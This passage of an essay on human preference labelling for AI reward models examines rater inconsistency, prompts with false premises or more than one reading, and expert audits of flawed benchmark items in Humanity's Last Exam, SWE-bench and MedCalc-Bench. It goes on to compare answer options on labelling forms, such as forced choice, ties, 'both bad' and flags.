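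Like Converse, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes by checking whether people gave the same answer twice. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people score a chatbot's replies on a 100-point scale. They found 136 cases in which one person had scored nearly identical material at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt, reply and model were exactly the same, and the scores differed by an average of 35 points. They then sorted these 44 cases into their four types of response, based on what probably produced the answers.

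| Type of response | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a polite greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political remark about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

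Some projects would treat the greeting as a flawed task. The annotation guide for *InterMT* (2025), a preference dataset of longer conversations, lists prompts that are only a word like "Hello" as invalid questions, along with questions that contain factual errors. By that standard, the PRISM rater accepted a flawed task three times. A reply that merely echoes the user's prompt is a different case, because it has plainly failed and should get a very low score. One rater gave such a reply 91 points on one occasion and 50 on another.

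The 57% in the table is the share of non-attitudes among 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores were inconsistent, and they say this sample cannot show how common non-attitudes are in preference labels. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the material. They decided that nobody could about a greeting, so it is not surprising that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. The filter also did not require the rest of the conversation to be the same, and a cheerful "You're welcome!" might deserve a high score after good advice and a low one after useless advice.

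The rates for individual raters are even less reliable. According to the paper, the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. But its main table lists 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), while an appendix lists 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. Because these totals differ so much, neither percentage is a safe estimate of how often raters contradict themselves.

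People also contradict themselves on sound tasks, so a reversal doesn't prove that a task was flawed. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 68% of choices stayed the same. Participants were judging answers to their own questions, written with or without facts about their lives, so nobody was better placed to say which answer they preferred. They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first called "much better", but only 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better", which is hard to distinguish from guessing in so small a sample.

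### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On these, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of 281 observations. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to increase a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

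On a pair of questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave ratings that differed by more than 30 points, but the group averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49. The individual shifts cancelled out, as random errors do. On the reactor prompts, the average dropped from 80 to 65. If the two requests are equivalent, this is systematic error, which pushes labels in one direction, and collecting more ratings of the same prompts would not remove it.

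The two prompts may not be equivalent, since "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless than "maximize reactor power output". One researcher judged whether the prompts were equivalent for all seven pairs. The paper's broader figure for PluriHarms, that 36% of pairs were inconsistent, needs even more care because it counts every gap of at least 15 points, including gaps on the four pairs where one prompt was supposed to be worse. Each rater's inconsistency rate is also based on at most seven pairs, so a single answer can change it by 14 percentage points.

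Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly draws five raters and takes the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The 18.6% figure matches the 17 flips alone if there were about 91 prompts, or all 28 flips if there were about 150. If there were 150, removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of the verdicts.

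"Inconsistent" also has a different meaning in this calculation. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme compared with random selections of their scores. Someone who gives 10 to a mild question about self-harm and 95 to a dangerous one will therefore look less consistent than someone who gives both 95, even if the two questions deserve different scores. Removing the people who look least consistent could remove some of the most careful readers.

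In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so leaving out the rest would make the dataset stricter. The analysis doesn't show that the stricter ratings are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Also, both of their datasets contain scores of single items, whereas preference raters choose between two responses.

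### Prompts with more than one reading

When a prompt is unclear, raters may disagree because they are answering different questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studied disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The paper sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. Differences over length were more common, at 38% and 44%.

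One of the underspecified prompts was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response gave a speech in the role of the server, while the other displayed the server's command prompt and waited for input. A rater can judge the responses well once she has decided what the prompt means, but the label doesn't record which meaning she chose. If the developer takes a majority vote, the vote decides what the user meant as well as which response was better, even though nobody asked the raters what the user meant.

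Zhang and colleagues also give an example with a loaded premise, in which a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that all people have the capacity for both privilege and oppression, and the other told the user that the assumption was wrong. Raters disagreed about which was better. The task was sound because one response corrected the premise, and the raters differed about how to handle a bad question. We can therefore infer little from this example about what they would have done if both responses had accepted the premise.

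The study looked only at disagreements, so it could not have found many flawed tasks of that kind. If every rater shown the two false accounts of England's victory picks the livelier one, the pair never enters the sample. The 20% and 22% are shares of disagreements, so the share of all prompts that are unclear could be much lower or higher.

### Whether inattention explains it

A simpler explanation for much of this is that raters aren't paying attention, and there is some evidence for it. Workers skip the ends of responses, and it's hard to see how anyone who had read a response that repeated the prompt could give it 91 points.

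Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as the explanation because raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent and because wording affected responses. The wording effect is weaker evidence than it looks, since a rater who skims is also likely to react to a conspicuous phrase like "ignoring alarms". Their data on individuals are more persuasive. Inconsistency varied smoothly across raters, with no separate group of bad ones, and age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. So excluding a few careless people probably won't solve the problem, though most people may still be careless some of the time.

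The results of Hosking and colleagues suggest that attention checks are a poor test of whether crowdworkers catch factual errors. Crowdworkers noticed nearly every response that belonged to another prompt, but in ordinary responses they reported factual errors only about a fifth as often as the researchers did. A rater can notice a misplaced response just by reading it, but to catch a false claim she has to know the facts already or look them up. A false premise in a prompt should be at least as hard to catch, because nobody has asked her to check the prompt.

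To separate these explanations, researchers could give raters the two responses that say England won, with a button for flagging the task, and tell half the raters beforehand that Spain won Euro 2024. If only the raters who were told flag the pair, the main problem is that raters lack the facts or don't check them. If the raters who were told still choose the livelier account, they are knowingly accepting a flawed task, which no attention check will detect.

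## Whether expert raters reject flawed tasks more often

In the England comparison, telling raters that Spain won Euro 2024 would give them a fact that a football expert already knows. Developers hire experts expecting them to catch faults that crowdworkers miss. But rejecting a flawed task takes more than knowing the facts. A rater may see that a response is false without noticing that the question is faulty too. Or she may notice both and still answer, because the client's form, scoring criteria or official answer implies that the task is fine.

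Subject knowledge helps people find false statements in responses. Benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to measure AI models, make it easier to study whether that knowledge also helps people question the task. Experts wrote or approved many benchmark questions that turned out to be faulty, and other experts found the faults later, when asked to look for them.

### Specialists on preference pairs

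For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used specialists for some prompts and general raters for others. Raters of science prompts needed a relevant degree, and raters of code prompts needed work experience in software engineering. The specialists agreed with each other about as much as the general raters did. Weighted Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general prompts.

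This is a poor test of expertise, because the groups judged different prompts and the science and code prompts may have been harder. The team also calculated agreement after removing outlying grades and every pair that even one rater had marked "Neither response is valid", which are the pairs that matter most here. Agreement also wouldn't show that the specialists were right to accept a task, since three chemists who overlook the same missing temperature can still agree perfectly. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same pairs, some of them flawed, and count the flags before any filtering.

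Hosking and colleagues' experiment offers slightly more direct evidence, since the researchers found far more factual errors than the crowdworkers did. But the researchers probably also took more time and cared more about the result, so we can't attribute the whole difference to knowledge.

### Errors that specialists wrote and approved

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by specialists in many subjects. Each question was supposed to be precise and have one objectively correct answer, and other experts reviewed the questions. But reviewers did not have to verify the question writer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

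FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later checked the chemistry and biology questions with its own software and a team of experts. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that it is probably a solid, and that scientists don't count it as terrestrial matter. A reviewer could know all this and still approve the question if she only checked that it was clearly worded and had a single answer.

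Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, compared with 15.4% for the exam as a whole. The 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when a question counted as doubtful if even one expert dissented. Much of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how many experts have to object.

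The way the exam was built probably also concentrated errors in it. Writers had to show that leading AI models got their questions wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The exam would then keep the 95 sound questions that the models got wrong and all 50 flawed ones, raising the share of flawed questions from 5% to 34%. The same thing could happen in a labelling project that sends experts only the pairs on which cheaper raters disagree, because some of those pairs will be hard and others will be flawed.

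*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Alibaba, is the most thorough correction. Outside experts judged the question, the official answer and the worked solution separately, and AI models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

More of the exam was sound than the 27% of questions that passed unchanged. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass unchanged, over 92% were validly worded and 59.6% had a correct answer, so at least half had both. The faults in those questions lay elsewhere, probably in the worked solution. Many of the uncertain questions are in fields like the humanities, where the team found it hard to establish a correct answer and deliberately held back from repairs.

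In mathematics, biology and medicine, the specialists were much better at writing valid questions than at answering them correctly. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass, over 92% were validly worded, but 38.2% had a wrong answer. One faulty answer concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the draft if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they run a calculation. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, since the question was about the algorithm. The writer evidently knew the subject well, and would probably have answered correctly without knowing so much about hardware.

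Other faults were in the question itself. One chemistry question gave molecular masses that could not all be true, so no answer could satisfy it. A chemist could detect this by doing the calculation, but not by judging whether the question looked reasonable.

When Zhai and colleagues changed a question or its answer, AI models did far better on the new version. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52% on these questions. This suggests that most of the corrections were right, but they also used models to help find the errors, which may explain part of the improvement.

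### Developers asked to look for faults

The SWE-bench benchmark tests whether AI models can fix real software bugs. A model receives a bug report and the program's code, then writes a fix that must pass automatic tests the model can't see. A task is flawed if the report leaves out something essential or if correct fixes fail the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers checked 1,699 tasks for underspecified descriptions and unfair tests. The developers first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 for each problem, where a 2 or 3 meant that the task was unusable. At least one developer gave a 2 or 3 to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks.

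One removed task was based on a report that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". A fix passed only if it displayed a warning with the exact wording that the library's developers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

These percentages are high partly because one objection was enough to flag a task. If each developer independently objected to one sound task in ten, about 27% of sound tasks would get at least one objection. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict, but it wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained. It published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

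This filter still missed many flawed tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, covering 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. Those alone make up 16% of SWE-bench Verified, and the other 362 tasks are unlikely to all be sound. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently using information from its training, so a task can be flawed even if a model has solved it.

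Most of the faults were again in the tests. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that a correct fix did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features the description never mentioned. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but gave the function another name would fail the tests.

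For each of these roughly 82 tasks, three experienced developers had looked for this kind of fault and none had rated it serious. The later review had twice as many reviewers, and they knew that a strong model kept failing on these tasks. The developers in 2024 had to imagine which correct solutions the tests might reject, which is hard for an unfamiliar program.

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but a later audit found that it also had broken tasks. OpenAI's automated process flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human reviewers identified 249.

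### Questions that a patient's notes cannot answer

MedCalc-Bench, a medical benchmark, is a closer parallel to the England question because some of its questions have no answer. A model reads notes about a patient and calculates a medical score. The benchmark's makers used GPT-3.5 to match notes with questions, GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, and their own programs to calculate the official answers. They also reviewed all 1,047 test cases by hand.

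Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, found three kinds of error in what remained:

- GPT-4 extracted the wrong fact. In one case it seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, which produced a physiologically impossible value.
- The program combined the facts incorrectly, for instance by counting one part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, twice.
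- The notes could not answer the question. One question asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

To estimate how common these errors were, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer five times from the notes. They did not show it the official answer, and they allowed it to reply "unknown". In 220 cases its consistent answer differed from the official one by more than 5%, and in another 66 it consistently replied "unknown". Together these make up 27.3% of the test cases.

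Three physicians on the team then worked through 50 of the disputed cases without seeing either answer. They agreed with the recalculated answer in 37 cases (74%) and with the official answer in 10 (20%). The 20% greatly understates how accurate the official answers are overall, because the team had picked cases where the two answers differed most. Only one physician worked on each case, so we also can't tell how often physicians would have disagreed with each other.

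The physicians' comments showed that some questions were incomplete, which their scores alone would not have shown. In at least eight cases, the question did not say which point in the patient's illness to use, such as admission or discharge. In others, the answer depended on which guideline applied. For example, to compare a large dose of the opioid methadone with morphine, a doctor would multiply it by 12 under older American guidance and by 4.7 under the current version. A doctor can easily choose one and calculate a score, but unless she writes down her assumption, the dataset will not show that the question was incomplete.

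Ye and colleagues then tested how the faulty answers affect training. They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the official answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Before training, both copies matched the physicians' answers on 28% of the 50 cases. Late in training, the first copy averaged 38.4% and the second 51.9%.

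That gap is about seven of the 50 cases, which the team chose because the two sets of answers disagreed on them. On 887 test cases the gap was 8.7 points, but the models were scored mostly against the recalculated answers, which favours the model trained on answers from the same source. On other medical tests the gap was about one point. Better answers clearly helped on the task itself, but we don't know how much they would help elsewhere.

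About 6% of the recalculated training answers were "unknown", so the copy trained on them could earn a reward for declining an impossible question, while the other copy was rewarded only for producing a number or a date. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of correcting wrong numbers. It also didn't use a reward model, since the training program compared each answer with a stored one.

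### Disagreeing with the client

These audits are better evidence that experts can find faults than that they will report them unasked. OpenAI asked the developers it recruited to report flawed tasks. The physicians never saw the official answers, so they did not have to contradict them. An expert whom an AI company pays to choose between two responses is not asked to report flaws in the task, and she may share the worries of the labelling workers in Buenos Aires, who took the client's interpretation to be correct by definition.

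Expertise could make raters either more or less likely to reject flawed tasks. A chemist who is sure of her subject may be more willing to tell a client that its scoring criteria are wrong. But she may also be better at guessing what a faulty question was supposed to ask, and answer that instead. A physician who is asked for a risk score but given no date may assume the request means the day of admission, because that is when she would normally calculate the score. Her guess may well be right, but the developer will not learn that the prompt was incomplete.

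A developer can hide the official answer until an expert has worked out her own, so that she doesn't simply defer to the client. The medical audit offers a little evidence on this, though from AI models rather than people. In a separate check, Ye and colleagues showed Gemini the official answers and how the makers had derived them, and it flagged 26.6% as likely errors, almost the same share as when it worked without them. People who depend on a client for work may be more inclined than a model to defer to its answer.

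### When to pay for experts

We can't use the error rates in these benchmarks to estimate how many preference pairs are flawed. Benchmark questions are unusually difficult, and many of the faults were in official answers, which ordinary preference pairs do not have. Preference raters may also disagree legitimately, whereas a medical score is usually right or wrong. But expertise did not make up for a lack of time in either setting. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam were experts, but the five-minute rule let them approve questions without checking the reasoning. Even a highly qualified preference rater faces the same difficulty when she has only a few minutes to judge two long technical answers.

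Any rater can look up the football result in the England comparison in a minute, so a developer would do better to pay ordinary raters for that time than to hire a football expert. Experts are worth their cost when a general rater could not check the responses even with a search engine and extra time, as with the sodium question. They add much less when the developer only wants to know which of two accurate answers is more pleasant to read.

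Experts can also concentrate on the tasks most likely to be flawed. The medical team used AI to choose cases for its physicians. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used statistical patterns in models' answers to select questions for review, and up to 84% of those questions were faulty. But any method that looks for disagreement will miss a fault that everyone overlooks, so experts should also see some pairs on which the other raters agreed.

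Developers should ask experts directly about the task as well as the responses. Before showing the responses, they can ask whether the prompt can be answered as written and what the expert would have to assume. The order matters because de Langis and colleagues found that raters seldom return to the prompt once they have started on the responses. Developers can then ask whether either response gets the main point right, and whether the scoring criteria would require the expert to prefer a response she believes is wrong.

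They also need to decide how many objections are enough to remove a task. OpenAI's rule of one objection in three suits a project with plenty of spare tasks, where losing some sound ones does little harm. If each pair takes an hour of a specialist's time, it makes more sense to show the objection to a second specialist before discarding the pair.

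## Choosing the answer options on the form

An expert who sees that a task is flawed can't report it if the form has only two buttons. More options would fix this, but each one also gives a hurried rater another way to avoid a hard comparison.

### Forced choice

NVIDIA has published the forms and guidelines for two of its preference datasets. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used a six-grade scale, which the company kept for HelpSteer3-Preference. The grades run from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better) without a 0, and −100 means "Neither response is valid". The team left out the middle grade to keep raters from staying neutral and to make them look closely for even small differences.

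The best evidence for this design comes from the same raters' scores. Before comparing two responses, they scored each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. When the two scores were equal, the raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. If they could have marked these pairs as ties, the developer might have lost many real preferences. Wang and colleagues also cite survey research from 2000 in which forced rankings separated people's preferences more finely than ratings did.

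But some of that 45.5% could be due to chance. The team averaged only the three closest grades for each pair, as it later did for HelpSteer3-Preference. Suppose that raters see no difference and choose between the two "slightly better" grades at random. Three raters would all agree 25% of the time. With four raters, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree, so the pair would always seem to show a preference. How much this inflates the figure depends on how many pairs had four or five raters. The guidelines also told raters to prefer the shorter response if they saw no other difference, so some of the agreement may only reflect this rule.

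Some raters resisted the forced choice. They wrote in their justifications that the responses were equal, although the form had no such grade.

A forced choice does the most harm when both responses are invalid. Suppose three raters know Spain won Euro 2024 and think responses A and B, which both say England won, are equally useless. If they must choose and they follow the rule about length, all three pick A. The developer sees perfect agreement, and a reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer short falsehoods to long ones. NVIDIA's raters could avoid this by choosing −100.

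### Ties

A tie button lets raters report that they see no difference. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines typically excluded ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues, using simulated data, that if people are indifferent between some responses but have to choose, the reward model misjudges how strong their preferences are. Letting raters decline to choose may also make the work less tiring. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) gave crowdworkers a "not sure" button because an earlier image study had found that it reduced stress and fatigue.

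The meaning of a tie is less clear. Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate on the site was 11.4% across pairs of models, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs. This suggests that ties often reflect similar quality.

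Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, which analysed three sets of Arena votes where 30% to 40% were draws. They found almost no link between draws and how close the models' overall ratings were. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on very easy prompts, probably because both models succeeded. Their draws probably include votes that both answers were bad, which could partly explain why their conclusion differs.

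A tie between A and B would be an honest answer to the England question, but it wouldn't show that both are bad. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, offers "both good" and "both bad" on its own comparison site instead of a single tie button. However, its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains that either vote is scored as half a win for each model, so the site's rankings don't use the distinction.

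### Rejecting both responses

People often reject both responses when the form lets them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Of these votes, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were "tie". A forced-choice form would have recorded the "both are bad" votes, about one in six, as preferences between two responses that the voter had rejected.

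This doesn't mean that one labelling task in six is flawed. Arena's visitors are volunteers who write their own prompts, sometimes to test the models, and they were judging models from 2023 and 2024. A voter can also dislike two answers and still have a valid reason for preferring one.

Voters' standard for "bad" also changes over time. Chen and colleagues compared votes on models that had not changed and found that, in 14 pairs of models that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the answers rather than ties, so some voters were apparently rejecting pairs they would earlier have ranked. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. A developer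 who collects "both bad" labels should therefore record their dates and keep including some fixed comparisons to measure the drift.

NVIDIA's "Neither response is valid" option is meant to be narrower. Under the guidelines for both datasets, raters should use it only for egregious failures, and should choose a preference if both responses do what the prompt asked without a critical error. In one example, the prompt is a question about what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 p.m. in San Francisco. The responses are 8 p.m. and 10 p.m., but the correct answer is 4 or 5 a.m. the next day, depending on daylight saving time. A rater forced to choose could defend 10 p.m. as slightly closer, but that preference would not be useful.

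For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues added a rule that raters may reject a pair only if both responses score 1 or 2 out of 5 for helpfulness. This keeps raters from discarding every hard prompt on which both models made mistakes. A rater who knows that Spain won should give both A and B a 1 and reject them. But a rater who likes B's writing might give it a 3, and she would then have to state a preference.

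A rejection is useful only if the dataset records it separately from the other options. LMArena (2025), which runs the Arena site, released 140,000 conversations with "tie" and "both_bad" as different outcomes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the Arena data prepared for analysis, codes a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Someone who sees only the 0 can't tell whether the voter preferred the other model or rejected both.

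Developers can keep these votes even though the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent them. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero to a related formula. The lower the scores of the two real models, the more likely voters are to reject both. A high score then means that a model is good, whereas a high Bradley–Terry score means only that the model is better than the others.

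No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to forms with and without a "both bad" button. Arena added its button on 29 April 2023, but the public log starts only five days earlier, so there are few earlier votes for comparison. The button could have a large effect, since far more people decline to answer a survey question when "don't know" is an option.

### "I don't know" and flags

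A rater who can't follow two chemistry answers has no grounds for calling both bad. She needs an "I don't know" option, so that the developer knows to find a different rater rather than better responses.

Zoia Butenko of the University of Oslo led the labelling of 1,242 response pairs for a dataset supported by the data company Toloka. Butenko explains in *Modeling human preference* that raters could choose either response, "both are good", "both are bad" or a separate "I don't know". They were also told to skip any task that needed university-level knowledge or more than 30 minutes. But ELOQUENT lab, which runs a prediction contest with the released data, lists every answer except "I don't know" in its description of the data. Anyone who trains on the data apparently can't tell which tasks the raters couldn't judge.

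Raters can also choose "I don't know" to avoid work. A rater who doesn't follow football could select it for the England comparison instead of looking up the result.

Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference first checked whether to flag the task, and a single flag ended the task. They could flag a task if it involved personal information, unsafe or copyrighted content, requests for medical or legal advice, responses that would exceed 2,000 words, or abilities the models lacked, such as opening a web page.

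The England prompt would get through all of these checks. One flag covered questions that needed information from after July 2024, but Spain won the final on 14 July, and no flag covered false premises. If only A and B are on the screen, the rater has to reject the responses instead, and the developer doesn't learn that the prompt was part of the problem.

Many of NVIDIA's flags also have little to do with whether a comparison makes sense. A doctor could easily compare two answers to a medical question that the guidelines exclude. The number of flags is therefore a poor measure of how many tasks were flawed unless the developer records the reason for each flag.

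Raters also need to be able to flag a task after reading the responses. On Scale AI's site, users can skip a comparison only before the responses appear, which prevents selective skipping that could bias the rankings. But raters can't tell that both responses are invalid until they read them. A labelling project can keep the flag available throughout and require a short reason, so that raters can't quietly drop the comparisons they dislike.

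### Scoring each response separately

Scoring each response separately can distinguish two bad responses from two good ones. A rater could score A and B at 1 out of 5 if both are bad, and score two excellent responses to another prompt at 5.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, raters scored each response for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They could also tick a box to indicate that the response "Should have addressed a false premise, mistake, or ambiguity in the prompt". They were to use this box only when the omission made the response confusing or misleading, as it does in A and B. The box is the most precise way on the form to record what is wrong with these two responses.

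Butenko's form separates the criteria differently. Raters compared each pair for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice. A rater judging the England responses could choose B for naturalness and "both are bad" for truthfulness, so the developer would learn which style the rater liked without mistaking B for a good answer. But a task took 10 to 15 minutes on average, partly because raters had to check facts and give sources.

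Developers often collect comparisons instead of scores because they expect people to agree more about which of two responses is better than about how good each one is. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this on 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, each judged by two of 33 people recruited through a graduate computer science course. Each person scored the responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses side by side. When comparing, they could also choose neither response, and did so 20% of the time. The researchers also derived a preference from the individual scores to compare the two formats.

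| Agreement between two people | Individual scores | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted κ for the scores, or for the direction and strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Weighted κ for the preferred response | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Same preference, or both had none | 54% | 59% |
| No opposing preferences | 86% | 81% |

Neither scoring nor direct comparison clearly produced more agreement between raters. The preference implied by a rater's scores exactly matched their own direct comparison only 60% of the time. Only about a quarter of the pairs with strong disagreement in one format also had it in the other.

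This was a small study of students, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. Participants were allowed to choose neither response, so the study can't show how a strict forced choice would have performed. But it weakens the assumption that comparisons are automatically more reliable, and it suggests that the form itself can make a pair look ambiguous.

Lawyers did better when they compared pieces of work than when they scored them against detailed criteria. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys judged AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The researchers had prompted a model to produce work at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. Individual comparisons matched that order 66.9% of the time, while scores matched it 54.2% of the time. Comparisons also took less than half as long. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces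 for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people decided faster and were more satisfied when they compared two items than when they rated one at a time.

The attorneys were working through long lists of criteria, which is much slower than giving one overall score. Their comparisons also didn't show whether even the best document was good enough to send to a client. A developer who wants to know both which response is better and whether each is acceptable can ask those two questions separately, as Chen and colleagues recommend. For the England prompt, a rater could answer that B is better and that neither is acceptable. She still has to choose between the responses, but she doesn't have to endorse a falsehood.

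The second question needs an explicit "no" option. *PairPref* treated every reply its annotators left unselected as rejected. On a paid task, an empty box could also mean the rater forgot the question or didn't bother to answer it.

### Writing or editing a response

A rater can sometimes fix the comparison herself. If she writes a better response, C, the developer gets two sound preference pairs, C over A and C over B. She could also edit A to say that Spain won, while keeping roughly the same length and tone. The edited version is especially useful because accuracy is almost the only difference from A that the reward model can learn from.

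Having the rater correct or write the preferred response is probably the most expensive option, since she has to find the right answer and write it well. The quality of the response also depends on her knowledge. A rater who thinks that England won may add more false detail to A, and a rater who knows no chemistry can't correct a chemistry answer. If she writes every preferred response from scratch, the reward model could also learn to reward her style.

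Requiring raters to write a better response every time they reject both options would be a mistake, because tired raters will choose B if that takes one click and rejecting both takes ten minutes of writing. The project can let raters reject a pair quickly, then pay someone to write a better response if the prompt is worth keeping.

### Which option fits which flaw

No single button covers every flaw. On a sensible form for most projects, raters would give a preference and mark whether each response is acceptable, and they could choose "I don't know" or raise a flag with a reason at any point. Judging separate criteria and rewriting responses take longer, so they are better kept for prompts where the extra detail matters.

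| Kind of flaw | Option that captures it | What is lost without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt has a false premise and neither response corrects it | A flag for the premise, plus an acceptability question | The developer may blame only the responses, or store the more appealing falsehood as a good answer |
| The prompt lacks a file or other information needed to judge it | A flag that ends the task and names what is missing | Raters guess what the user meant, and nobody repairs the prompt |
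| Both responses fail on the main point | "Neither response is valid", or separate scores | A bad response becomes "chosen" because the other was worse, shorter or duller |
| The criterion is unclear, or two criteria conflict | A choice for each criterion, and a flag with a comment | One label mixes judgements of accuracy, style and safety |
| The rater lacks the knowledge to judge | "I don't know", stored separately from "both bad" | A guess looks like an informed preference, and the task never reaches an expert |
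| The form displays the wrong text | A flag with a comment | Raters judge something the developer didn't intend to show |
| The database stores the wrong answer | None, because the error happens after the rater submits | Only a later check of the records can find it |

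## Instructions, training and pay that make rejection possible

A rejection button is useful only if instructions and training teach raters when to press it and the pay rules don't make them lose money by doing so. Good evidence shows that instructions and training change people's answers, although most of it comes from tasks other than comparing two texts. The case for paying raters to flag flawed tasks is based mostly on arithmetic.

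### NVIDIA's rules for bad prompts

Consistent rules about bad prompts are hard to write, as the guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference show. Wang and colleagues have raters flag a missing file. For a false premise, raters instead tick a box if a response should have addressed it but didn't, and prefer a response that does. They must not tick the box if the response "follows a natural interpretation of the prompt that can be clearly understood". If a conversation begins nonsensically, raters should still judge how well the response deals with it.

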